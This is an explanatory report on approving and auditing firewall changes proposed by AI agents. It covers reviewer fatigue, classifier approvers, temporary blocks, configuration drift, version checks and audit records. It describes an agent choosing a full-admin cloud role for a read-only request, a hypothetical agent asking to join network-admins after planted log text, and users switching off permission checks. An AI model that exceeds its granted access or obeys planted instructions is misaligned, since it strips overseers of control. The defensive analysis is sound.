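Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission (an earlier company figure was 93%). A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session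 and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on a real system, because no project of their own was at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results to justify letting its own classifier take over most approvals. Firewall engineers might do better than the testers because they have more to lose from a mistake, or worse because some of them review changes in the middle of the night.

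People also find ways to avoid reviewing. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Similarly, an engineer at the freight company who tires of approving blocks might quietly give the agent the right to make them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they read them. The figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger, because some of these rejections must be about taste or efficiency, not safety. A plan describes a whole piece of work, while a permission request concerns one command and interrupts someone in the middle of another task. A company that wants its reviewers to scrutinize changes should probably send them fewer and larger decisions.

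### Four hundred proposals a day

If an agent at a larger company proposes 400 policy changes a day and sends every one to a person, reviewing them at three minutes each takes 20 hours. An employee who can spend six hours of a shift on reviews gets through 120, so the company needs four reviewers a day, spread across day and night.

Even constant staffing leaves a queue. One reviewer always on duty would be busy for a share *u* = 20/24 of the time, about 83%. If proposals arrive at random and each takes *s* = 3 minutes, the average wait before a review begins is

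*us* / (2(1 − *u*)) = 7.5 minutes.

Adding the review itself brings the average to ten and a half minutes. But alerts cluster during attacks, when delay does the most harm. If an attack produced 60 proposals at once, the reviewer would finish the last one three hours later.

A tired reviewer can get through the day's 400 proposals in a little over two hours by spending 20 seconds on each. If four of the 400 were harmful and reviewers caught them as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about one harmful proposal every two days and approve about seven.

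Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't make the requests less monotonous. If 340 of the proposals are small temporary blocks, a gateway can check those against fixed limits instead, leaving 60 for reviewers. Those 60 take three hours at the same speed, or ten hours at ten minutes each. Ten hours is half the original workload, and the slower pace gives reviewers time to ask who uses an address before they block it.

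### Whether a second AI model can approve

Companies could also have another AI model review proposed changes. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and did equally well in long sessions. Anthropic commissioned Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier with synthetic cases, and the improved classifier missed 7% of them. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, a company with 400 harmless proposals a day would have one or two wrongly blocked.

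In one incident that Anthropic describes from its own offices, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the change. A human reviewer who saw only a familiar request for billing access might have approved it.

A good approver also has to be independent of the proposer, and running it as a separate program isn't enough. If the proposer suggests a harmful change with probability *x* and the approver misses such a change with probability *y*, the probability that a harmful change gets through is *xy* only if their mistakes are unrelated. Two copies of one model would often misread the same sentence in the same way, which would make the risk higher than *xy*.

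Anthropic's published counts show that even a person and a model can make the same mistakes. The classifier and the testers both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110. The classifier blocked another 800 that testers had approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier had let through. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's misses instead of 6. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%, though a rested engineer with a stake in the result would presumably catch more than the testers did.

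Planted text can also undermine independence, because an instruction that misleads the agent may mislead an approving model that reads the same log. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or most of what the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway its decision, and an outsider's text doesn't reach it directly. In Anthropic's tests, showing the classifier more of this material made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

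The drawback of this design is that the classifier often cannot determine where the agent got a detail. This matters more for a firewall than for most coding tasks. A model given only a request to block 203.0.113.40 can check the size of the block but not whether that address attacked anyone. The freight company could give it selected facts from the log, such as addresses, times and numbers of attempts, and leave out every field where visitors can enter their own text.

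The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, but also require a person's approval when the stakes are high. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, despite its results. OpenAI likewise says an advisory model should never be the only safeguard. A second model works best when it can refuse a change or send it to a person, since a mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a mistaken approval. If its approval alone is ever enough, the gateway's fixed limits should still apply.

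### What attack speed does and does not justify

Security companies argue that people are too slow to approve defensive changes. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike says intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread, and 27 seconds at the fastest. VentureBeat reports that the average was 48 minutes in 2024. Elia Zaitsev, also of CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat there was "almost no conceivable way" for security teams to keep up without agents of their own. CrowdStrike sells such agents, but the basic point does not depend on its exact numbers, because no one can read, consider and approve a change in 27 seconds.

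In the average case, a three-minute review fits into the 29 minutes if the detector reacts quickly and an engineer is at the keyboard, but not if the change is twentieth in a queue. Attack speed is a reason to let an agent make a change only if the change stops an intruder from spreading. Isolating a laptop does that under an existing rule, so it may need no policy change. Attack speed doesn't justify letting an agent open access, delete an old rule or make a block permanent, because none of these has to happen within half an hour.

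Official advice puts more weight on the damage an agent could do. In guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks and requiring human approval before any high-impact action. They say a person should step in when an agent tries to open outgoing network connections or delete critical records. The two recommendations fit together a little awkwardly, since an agent confined to low-risk tasks should never reach a high-impact action. Perhaps they expect some organizations to give agents riskier tasks than they advise, or want a safeguard in case an agent drifts into riskier work.

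In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organizations to begin with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy as confidence and assurance grow. It still wanted approval points for higher-risk activities and a way to reverse agents' actions. This is close to OpenAI's position on pre-approved containment.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a temporary block is low-risk. Blocking an unknown foreign address usually is, but blocking a hospital's laboratory server clearly is not, and the agencies write for organizations that run such systems.

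A company can give its agent different levels of autonomy for different actions. The freight company could let the agent read logs freely and add one-hour blocks within the gateway's limits. The agent would need approval to switch off a rule, and it could draft but not make changes that delete a rule or open access. If the agent repeatedly blocked customers, the company would go back to approving each block. Several months without such problems would be a reason to consider longer blocks, but would not be enough to justify letting the agent open access, because a good record with blocks shows little about how it handles other changes.

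Many companies have already moved faster than the official advice. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a live environment with nobody checking its work.

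When changes don't need prior approval, a company depends on finding mistakes afterwards. Although 84% of the respondents said they could see how their AI systems reach data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If everyone was asked about both approvals and auditing, at least 21% of the organizations had given up some approvals and could not audit everything their agents did.

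Zorz discusses these results with Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections between systems and would benefit if companies decided they needed firmer limits. The answers are also managers' beliefs about their companies, which nobody checked against the actual systems. Nandakumara would hold the business leader who approved an agent's use responsible for the outcome and the head of security responsible for the agent's limits, though for a firewall agent these may well be the same person.

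### Changes that expire unless someone confirms them

A company can also let a change take effect immediately and expire unless a person confirms it. For example, at 2:12 the gateway blocks an address for an hour and alerts the on-call engineer, who can confirm the block, cancel it or let it expire.

What happens when nobody responds depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Result if nobody responds |
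|---|---|
| Approval before the change | The change never takes effect |
| Temporary change | The change takes effect, then ends |
| Emergency change with implicit approval | The change stays in force |

Prior approval fails badly if the attack is real and the engineer is asleep, and implicit approval does if the change is wrong and nobody notices. Making the change temporary limits the harm in both cases but doesn't eliminate it.

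A simple calculation shows when it is the better choice. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed block is right and *w* the number of minutes before a person decides. A real attack does harm *a* for every minute it continues, and a wrong block does harm *b* for every minute it lasts. Waiting for approval costs *paw* on average, because a justified block comes *w* minutes late. A temporary block that lasts until the decision costs (1 − *p*)*bw*, because a wrong block stays for *w* minutes. The temporary block is better if

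*a*/*b* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The delay *w* cancels out, so a slow reviewer makes both arrangements worse in the same proportion. The better choice depends on how often the agent is right. In the earlier example of a detector that flags 99 attackers and about 1,000 harmless addresses, blocking first is worthwhile only if an attack does more than ten times as much harm per minute as a wrong block. With a threat feed that leaves 89 correct blocks and 10 wrong ones, that threshold falls to about one-ninth.

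Real harm grows unevenly. An intruder who has reached one laptop may do little damage for 20 minutes, then much more once the intrusion spreads. That favours blocking before review whenever the reviewer might take longer than 20 minutes. A wrong block can also do most of its damage immediately, as on a hospital ward, in which case lifting it early doesn't help much.

If the agent's block ends at 3:12 and the first engineer starts work at 7:00, the attacker has almost four hours to return. A block that lasted until 7:00 would cover the gap, but a mistaken block on the customs broker would last just as long. The gateway could allow one renewal if the attack continues and then phone the on-call engineer. Unlimited renewals could make a block permanent without anyone confirming it.

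This method doesn't suit changes that loosen access, because someone may copy data before the change expires, and the expiry can't undo that. An agent should wait for approval before it loosens anything, except when it ends one of its own blocks early.

A reviewer who confirms a temporary change has better evidence than one who approves a proposal. By then the firewall has logged every connection the block refused, so the engineer can see whether it stopped 4,000 break-in attempts or cut off a customs broker. Reviewers can still start confirming changes out of habit, as they can with approvals, and a careless confirmation would keep a mistaken block in place when it would otherwise have expired after an hour. The company can limit the harm by having each confirmation extend the block for only 30 days. A permanent block would have to go through the normal change process, where a different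 person can review it.

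## Configuration drift and automatic correction

Many organizations keep a description of how their systems should be set up, the *declared configuration*, in files that staff can review. *Configuration drift* is a growing difference between those files and what the systems actually run. A *reconciler* is software that repeatedly compares the two and corrects the difference, so it needs an administrative right over everything it manages. It can remove a firewall block within minutes if the files don't include it, even if an engineer has confirmed the block.

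### How drift arises

Terraform, a widely used tool made by HashiCorp, sets up cloud systems from declared files. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* lists manual changes and other automation tools among the causes of drift. In *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) draw on interviews with a major cloud provider. They explain that engineers bypass the files during an incident because a direct command is faster than editing a file and deploying it. Microsoft Sentinel's playbooks are among the fast tools they name. Drift remains if nobody later copies the emergency change back into the files.

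A failed update can cause drift even if no one bypasses the configuration files. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud server that starts without its intended firewall rules because of a silent error, while Terraform reports success. It also describes an operator who temporarily opens a port for remote login during an incident. If the operator forgets to close the port, it stays open without being recorded in the configuration files.

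Drift is also likely when several tools write to the same object. At the freight company, the agent's gateway, an older playbook and an administrator might all edit one blocklist, each with permission. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, cites a report from Firefly, which sells software for managing drift, in which two-thirds of organizations had measurable drift every week.

### The reconciler's loop

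Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares this kind of software to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off to bring it closer to the setting. For a firewall, the loop works as follows:

1. Read the declared rules, *S*, from the files.
2. Read the running rules, *R*, from the firewall.
3. Compute the difference, which consists of rules in *R* but not in *S* and rules in *S* but not in *R*.
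4. Revert the difference by changing *R* to match *S*, adopt it by changing *S* to match *R*, or raise an alert and change neither.
5. Wait, then start again.

The comparison with a thermostat breaks down at the fourth step. A thermostat's setting is normally what somebody wants, but a declared file may be out of date, and then the firewall is right and the file is wrong. The difference between them doesn't show which is the case:

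| What the reconciler finds | Revert | Adopt | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency block missing from the files | The attacker can connect again | The block becomes permanent | The block stays until someone decides |
| A port that an intruder opened | The port closes | The opening becomes official | The port stays open until someone decides |

Whoever chooses the setting for the fourth step is therefore making security policy, even if the setting looks like a technical option. Anyone who can edit the declared files also has administrative control of the firewall, because the reconciler will apply whatever they write.

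Products have different defaults. Argo CD keeps Kubernetes clusters in line with declared files, but its *Automated Sync Policy* explains that a change made directly to a running cluster does not trigger a correction unless the operator switches on self-healing. A separate option lets Argo CD delete undeclared objects, but even with that option on, by default it will not delete everything when the declared source is empty. This protects against mistakes like the empty query that made Cloudflare's program start deleting every customer's address blocks.

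When someone runs Terraform, it compares the declared files with the real systems and proposes changes to make the systems match. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* warns that this may unintentionally destroy or recreate resources. HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation* describes a mode that updates only Terraform's record of what exists. An older command did this without letting anyone review the result, and HashiCorp now calls it less safe. To keep a change made outside Terraform, someone must also update the declared files, or the next ordinary run will propose to undo it.

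Alerting seems the safest choice, but it only helps if someone reads the alerts. Bhagvanthakur's tool, tfdrift, sorts drift into four levels of severity and rates changes to firewall rules and access policies as critical. In a test with 62 deliberate changes, showing only the top two levels reduced the alerts to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes. (Bhagvanthakur gives this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%.)

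The tool rates a change by which setting changed, not by its new value, so it would rate opening a port the same as closing one. It also gives tag changes its lowest rating, which would be a mistake on firewalls such as Palo Alto's, where a tag can put an address into a blocked group.

### A block that lasts ten minutes

Suppose the freight company keeps its whole firewall configuration in declared files, including the contents of the agent-blocks list. A reconciler runs every ten minutes and reverts any differences from those files. The agent's gateway writes directly to the firewall.

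| Time | What happens | Traffic to 203.0.113.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2:12 | Just after the reconciler's run, the gateway adds the agent's one-hour block | Refused |
| 2:22 | The reconciler finds an entry that is not in the files and removes it | Allowed |
| 2:24 | A new alert arrives, and the agent has the gateway block the address again | Refused |
| 2:32 | The reconciler removes the entry again | Allowed |

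Both programs work as designed and report success, yet the attacker has a connection for two minutes in every ten. The agent also uses six of the ten entries it may add in an hour. With two attackers it would need twelve, so the gateway would start referring blocks to the on-call engineer.

*Kivi* (2023), which presents a tool for checking how clusters are managed, collects real failures of this kind. In one case, the settings of the Kubernetes scheduler, which places programs on machines, conflicted with those of the descheduler, which removes programs from unsuitable machines, so the two placed and evicted the same program in a loop. A company could watch for such loops by raising an alert whenever an object changes back and forth more than twice in an hour.

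Alerts would reveal the conflict but not settle it. The company could settle it in three ways.

**The gateway can write the block to the declared source.** It adds the entry to the files first and then to the firewall, so the reconciler finds that they match. The block also survives if someone rebuilds the firewall from the files. But the gateway has to remove the entry from both places when the block expires. If it cleared only the firewall at 3:12, the reconciler would put the block back at 3:22 and keep it there indefinitely. If every edit to the files needs a person's approval, the block has to wait for that approval.

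**One option is to reserve a section for the agent.** The files declare the rule "refuse whatever is on agent-blocks" but leave out the list's contents, which the reconciler ignores. This is quick and simple, and the reconciler still protects the rule itself, but it no longer detects entries that an intruder adds or deletes. To catch those changes, the gateway would have to compare the list with its own record, which would make it a small reconciler too. A rebuilt firewall would also start with an empty list.

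**The gateway can mark the block as a temporary exception.** Before adding the block, it writes the entry and its expiry time to a record of exceptions that the reconciler reads. The reconciler leaves the entry in place until 3:12 and removes it on the next run after that, even if the gateway's own timer has failed. The record of exceptions is policy data, and anyone who can write to it freely can protect any change from correction. The reconciler should therefore accept exceptions only from the gateway, only for this list and only for an hour.

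A temporary exception suits a one-hour block best, because the reconciler will remove the block when the exception expires, as a backup to the block's own timer. A block that an engineer has extended for 30 days belongs in the declared files, where other staff can see it and a rebuild will preserve it.

### Letting a model edit the declared files

An agent that writes to the declared source has to edit a file correctly, which is harder than it looks. Davineni (2026) tested this in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* with 83 small changes to Kubernetes configuration files, such as setting a new memory limit. The models were given the right change and only had to apply it. Each model attempted every change five times, for 415 attempts per method.

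When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its edits as *diffs*, which list lines to remove and add, a strict program rejected nearly all of them, mostly because the line numbers were wrong. A tolerant program applied 96% of the diffs, but 14% of those produced a wrong file without an error message. In a firewall's files, such a mistake could open the intended port on the wrong server.

Having the model rewrite the entire file worked 97.6% of the time with Sonnet 5 and 2.4% with a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. On six of the 83 changes, Sonnet 5 got the same request right on some attempts and wrong on others. Davineni instead has the model name only the object, the setting and the new value, and ordinary code changes only that setting. This succeeded every time, as expected, because the model never edits the file. The software then opens a request that a person must approve.

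About 80 of the changes were to a single file, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Davineni's method also only replaces existing values, while a block requires adding a new entry. The freight company's gateway could apply the same principle by taking an address from the agent and adding the line itself.

### How an old plan emptied an AWS address record

Automated writers can also conflict when they are copies of the same program, as happened in AWS's northern Virginia region on the night of October 19, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, lost its entry in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses.

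A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, independently apply the plans to the directory, so the work continues if one copy fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates DynamoDB's names one by one and retries any that another Enactor is updating.

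That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events is the one AWS reports:

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in the directory |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109, then gets delayed | | 109 |
| Still retrying | Applies plan 150 everywhere | 150 |
| Writes plan 110, relying on its earlier check | Starts cleaning up old plans | 110 |
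| | Deletes all plans before 130, including 110 | None |

The clean-up removed every address for the region's main DynamoDB name at 11:48 p.m., and programs that looked up the name could no longer connect. New plans should have repaired the record, but deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that kept every Enactor from applying another one. AWS does not say what the inconsistency was. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the directory by hand by 2:25 a.m. Other services took longer to recover, and the disruption ended at 2:20 that afternoon.

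The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor wrote its plan. Checking the version at the moment of writing avoids this. The directory accepts a new plan only if its number is higher than that of the current plan, and it compares the numbers and writes the plan in one indivisible step. When the slow Enactor tries to write plan 110, the directory already holds plan 150, so it rejects the write. The clean-up then deletes plan 110 harmlessly, because nothing uses it.

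AWS already updated each name in a single transaction, which prevented half-applied plans, but the check that the plan was new enough happened outside that transaction. Repeating the check just before the write would shorten the gap without closing it, since another Enactor could still write in between. The clean-up also needs its own check that a plan is not in use before it deletes the plan.

Later that morning, another automatic correction made matters worse. AWS removes load balancers, which distribute traffic, from the directory when they fail a health check. New servers were going into service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment failed its checks and was removed, then restored when the next check succeeded. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by switching off part of the automation. AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove this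 way. It also turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault. It could turn them off only because people could manage the records without them.

### Version checks for AI agents

An AI agent may take minutes to decide on a change after reading the current policy, and other changes may occur in the meantime. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested several checks against this problem in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They used 16 kinds of operation, such as granting a role or deleting a file, and altered the data between the agent's read and its write. Some alterations made the planned operation unsafe, but others, such as a new audit note, did not.

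In the main tests, a version check stopped every unsafe write, but it also stopped 80% of the harmless ones. Checking the conditions that make the operation safe stopped none of the harmless writes. For a block, these might be that the alert is still open and the address is still not on the never-block list. This method's weakness is that somebody has to list every condition. When the researchers added five hazards that their conditions did not cover, all five got through.

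The source of the version number also matters. When the language model supplied the number, 4.9% of all its decisions led to an unsafe write. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 44% of its proposals, and about 15% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. When the software around the model recorded the number instead, there were no unsafe writes. In the freight company's approval procedure, the agent submits the policy version along with its change. It would be safer for the gateway to record the version when the agent reads the policy.

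An agent whose write is rejected needs to know what changed. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that gives the agent the current file and the changes since it last read the file. The system also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

Checking only the object being written can still miss a conflict. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on one Kubernetes cluster. One was replacing a faulty version of some programs while the other was creating a trial copy of one of them. The second agent read the program's version before the first had repaired it, so it copied the fault. Both agents reported success. They had written to different objects, so each write would have passed a version check on its own object.

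Checking whether anything an agent read has since changed would catch this, but agents read so much that they would constantly have to start over. In ten workloads that Lyu and colleagues designed to cause conflicts, this approach was slower than running one agent at a time. Their system instead notifies an agent of the change and lets it repair its plan. It was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time, with nearly the same accuracy. However, it depends on the agent's judgement, and in 5% of trials a cheap model misjudged whether a notification mattered. Notifications are a good way to help an agent revise its plan, but a firewall should still apply a fixed check before accepting the result.

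### Knight Capital's eighth server

Version checks protect against old data overwriting new data, but not against an update that never reaches a machine. The best-known case involves trading software rather than a security policy. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the trading firm lost more than $460 million after one server missed an update.

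In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages on the eight servers that sent its customers' share orders to the market. A technician forgot one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a *flag*, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

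When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. All eight servers then ran the same software, which ended the drift but increased the losses because Power Peg now ran on all of them. Reverting to an earlier configuration is safe only if everything that depends on it is reverted too, but the incoming orders still used the flag with its new meaning. A firewall could fail similarly if staff restored an old rule set in which agent-blocks was a list of permitted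 addresses.

The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. A reconciler that compared the servers with the declared version every few minutes could have made that check, provided the declared version was the new one. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### AI agents that detect and repair drift

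A simple comparison can show that a server has the wrong software, but other drift is harder to find because it may appear only as odd behaviour spread across many logs. Abuzakuk and colleagues built RIVA, in which one AI agent decides what to check and another runs the tools. The agents must check each property with two different tools before reaching a conclusion, in case one tool is wrong.

The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark that deploys cloud applications and inserts faults. The agents had to notice a fault, locate it or explain it. In some runs, a tool for reading logs or measurements returned nothing. All the agents used the open model gpt-oss-120b.

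| | All tools working | One tool faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| RIVA | 43.8% | 50.0% |

The single agent lost less than one percentage point when a tool failed, so there was little to recover from, although Abuzakuk and colleagues present the second column as a recovery from faulty tools. RIVA even did better with a faulty tool than without one. Most of its advantage probably comes from dividing the work between two agents, which is how the researchers explain the gain with working tools. RIVA solved nothing when they required three different tools per check, because the benchmark didn't offer enough tools. The tasks involve diagnosing faults in general, so they measure drift detection only indirectly. Even at 50%, an agent like this can suggest where to look but should not trigger corrections by itself.

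Agents have done better at updating declared files once a change is known. NSync, built by Yang and colleagues, reads the cloud provider's log of management commands and discards those that changed nothing or that later commands undid. A language model then infers the purpose of the remaining changes and edits the Terraform files to match. It cannot test its edits on live systems, so it uses read-only tools to check for remaining differences and tries again if it finds any.

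To test this, the researchers made 372 changes to the cloud systems of five public projects, the largest of which had 1,930 resources. They counted a tool's edit as correct if Terraform then found nothing left to change apart from adding new resources to its records. NSync, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on the first attempt in 80% of cases and within three attempts in 97%. The rates for a general-purpose agent using the same model were 49% and 71%. The agent sometimes failed because it chose to undo the outside change instead of recording it.

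### Adopting an unauthorized change

Whether undoing a change counts as a failure depends on who made the change and why. Yang and colleagues assume that every change they find belongs in the declared files, and leave telling wanted changes from unwanted ones to future work. The assumption is reasonable for testing whether an agent can edit the files correctly, but would be dangerous as a default for security rules.

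Suppose an intruder steals an administrator's password and opens the freight company's remote-login port to the whole internet. An agent that adopts drift finds the command in the log, infers that someone wanted remote maintenance, and adds the rule to the declared files with an explanatory comment. By the measure used for NSync, this is a complete success because the declared files now match the live configuration.

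The intruder is now better off, because the drift alert disappears and the reconciler puts the rule back if an engineer later deletes it from the firewall by hand. Any new firewall the company builds from the files will have the same opening.

The information that might expose the intruder can also get lost. NSync treats details of the user's account as noise in the log and removes timestamps. Neither is needed to reproduce a change, but a security team would want to know about a command from an unfamiliar account at four in the morning.

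Adoption can also combine the limited permissions of two agents. The response agent may be able to change the firewall but not the declared files, while the adopting agent can change only the files. Together they can make permanent any change that the response agent can make, including one triggered by text that an outsider planted.

Before adopting a change, an agent should therefore need evidence that someone authorized it. The change's presence on the firewall is not evidence of that. The company could require an approval record for the exact change and have someone who did not make the change review any adoption that loosens access. A semantic comparison of the old and new files would show the reviewer what the adoption newly allows.

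If the reconciler finds no approval for a running rule that opens a port, closing the port at once would stop an intruder, but it could also cut off a customs broker if an engineer opened the port for them during a night-time emergency and didn't record it. The company could have the reconciler close such ports immediately and phone the on-call engineer, who can reopen one as a temporary exception. Engineers would then have to record emergency openings when they make them, which is easier than working out weeks later why a port is open.

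## Recording and reviewing policy changes

Engineers have to decide what to record about an emergency change, and whoever builds an agent's gateway has to decide the same for automatic changes. Months later, someone who wasn't there may need to know who asked for a change, which agent made it, under which grant and on what evidence. They will also want to know what changed, which tests it passed, who approved it, when it expires and what happened afterwards. In the survey Zorz reported, only 49% of managers said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, so many companies could not find all this out.

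### One complete record

At 2:12 the freight company's gateway let the response agent block 203.0.113.40 for an hour. A full record of that change could look like this:

| Question | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what asked? | Scanner alert 5127 at 02:10, malware on laptop FIN-114; no person | SIEM |
| Which agent acted? | response-agent, release 3.4, session 8861 | Gateway |
| Under which grant? | Grant for agent-blocks, version 6 | Gateway |
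| On what evidence? | 212 uploads from FIN-114 to 203.0.113.40 since 01:48 | Firewall log |
| What changed? | Added 203.0.113.40/32 to agent-blocks at 02:12:04; list version 1203 became 1204; rules stayed at version 57 | Gateway |
| Which tests did it pass? | Alert open; 1 address (limit 256); no overlap with never-block list, version 31; fourth entry in 60 minutes (limit 10) | Gateway |
| Who approved it? | Nobody individually; the head of security signed the grant on 2 March | Gateway |
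| When does it expire? | 03:12:04 | Gateway |
| What followed? | Firewall refused 38 connections; gateway removed the entry at 03:12:05 | Firewall and gateway |
| What reason did the agent give? | "Laptop is sending files to an unfamiliar server" | Agent |

The approval row contains "nobody individually" because a blank could also mean that the gateway lost the approval. The gateway later adds the outcome as a new entry with the same change number instead of editing the old one. It should also record the requests it refuses. The agent's refused request to join network-admins that night changed nothing, but it may be the only sign that someone had planted instructions in a log.

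The record has to include the blocked address. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard for agents lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A record with only these fields could show that the agent added an entry to a list, but not which address it blocked.

The source column matters because a record is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. Its policy requires a separate authorization server to issue a grant naming the recipient and the attachment.

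For one email, the logs from the agent, the server and the mail gateway all match. For another, the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's statement. A third email can't be judged because the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving it to new storage. Like the click in the chat window, a note from the freight company's agent that "the engineer agreed" would not be an approval.

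### Replaying a past decision

Suppose the on-call engineer carelessly approves the agent's other request that night, to block all of 198.51.100.0/24 for an hour starting at 2:44. At 3:05 the firewall refuses a connection from the customs broker, whose address is in that range. When the broker calls at nine to complain, the block has already expired, and an engineer who tests the connection finds that it works.

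The engineer could still find the cause if the firewall's log recorded the policy version used for each decision. Suppose the entry for 3:05 shows version 57 of the rules and version 1208 of the list. The engineer retrieves both from storage, runs the broker's request through them and gets a refusal. The rules allow the same request with version 1207 of the list. The change that created version 1208 therefore caused the refusal, and its record includes the name of the engineer who approved it. Searching a thousand versions would take about ten such tests, provided the result changed only once.

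Replaying decisions also helps a company measure the damage from a rule that let too much through. It can rerun every request that the firewall allowed while the faulty rule was in force, then investigate the ones that the corrected policy blocks.

Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes the log of an open-source policy engine. Each entry contains the request, the result, the time, a unique number for the decision and the revision of the policy that produced it. Some rules depend on information that can change, such as another server's reply. The log can store those replies so that a later rerun uses the same ones. A company that keeps lists separately from the rules that use them also has to record the list version.

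However, such a log can have gaps. Open Policy Agent leaves out the stored replies if an entry gets too large, and it discards entries above a rate limit if an administrator has set one. An attacker might therefore hide a request by sending thousands of others at once. Administrators can also write rules that drop certain decisions from the log, and one example in the documentation drops requests that the policy allowed. This saves space, but investigators need records of allowed requests when a rule has admitted too many people.

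### Telling an agent from a person

If an agent opens the firewall's web interface in an administrator's browser, the firewall records only the administrator's account. Elia Zaitsev of CrowdStrike told VentureBeat that an agent using a person's browser looks "indistinguishable" from that person. According to VentureBeat, agents' activity in general looks the same as a person's under most default logging settings.

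Zaitsev's remedy is to look at *process ancestry*. Every program is started by another one, and security software can trace this chain back. A browser that the administrator opened from the desktop has a different parent from one that an AI application opened. CrowdStrike sells software that does this, but the method is sound. However, it shows only which program opened the browser, not who gave the instructions, so an agent working through an extension in a browser that the administrator had already opened would probably appear under the administrator's own process.

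Giving each agent its own account and keys is more reliable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving every agent a unique cryptographic identity, keeping a registry of approved agents, and denying access to any agent not in it. OpenAI also wants agents to have identities distinct from employees', and would identify each agent by a combination of its software, the running copy, the task and often the session. A record can then show that response-agent acted for a particular engineer, which would be unclear if the two shared an account.

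Some platforms have started to record whether an AI agent took an action. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of software development tools, GitHub's event records have one field for this and another that links to the agent's session. The study also found that the coding tool Cursor issues tokens that identify one run of a cloud agent, but not necessarily the process that obtained the token, because any process on the agent's virtual machine that can reach the right connection point can get one.

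Knowing which agent acted does not show who directed it. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) shows that a person's private instructions could produce anything an agent does by itself. Observers can sometimes rule a person out, for example if the agent responded to an event faster than anyone could have typed. Otherwise they need to see the instructions.

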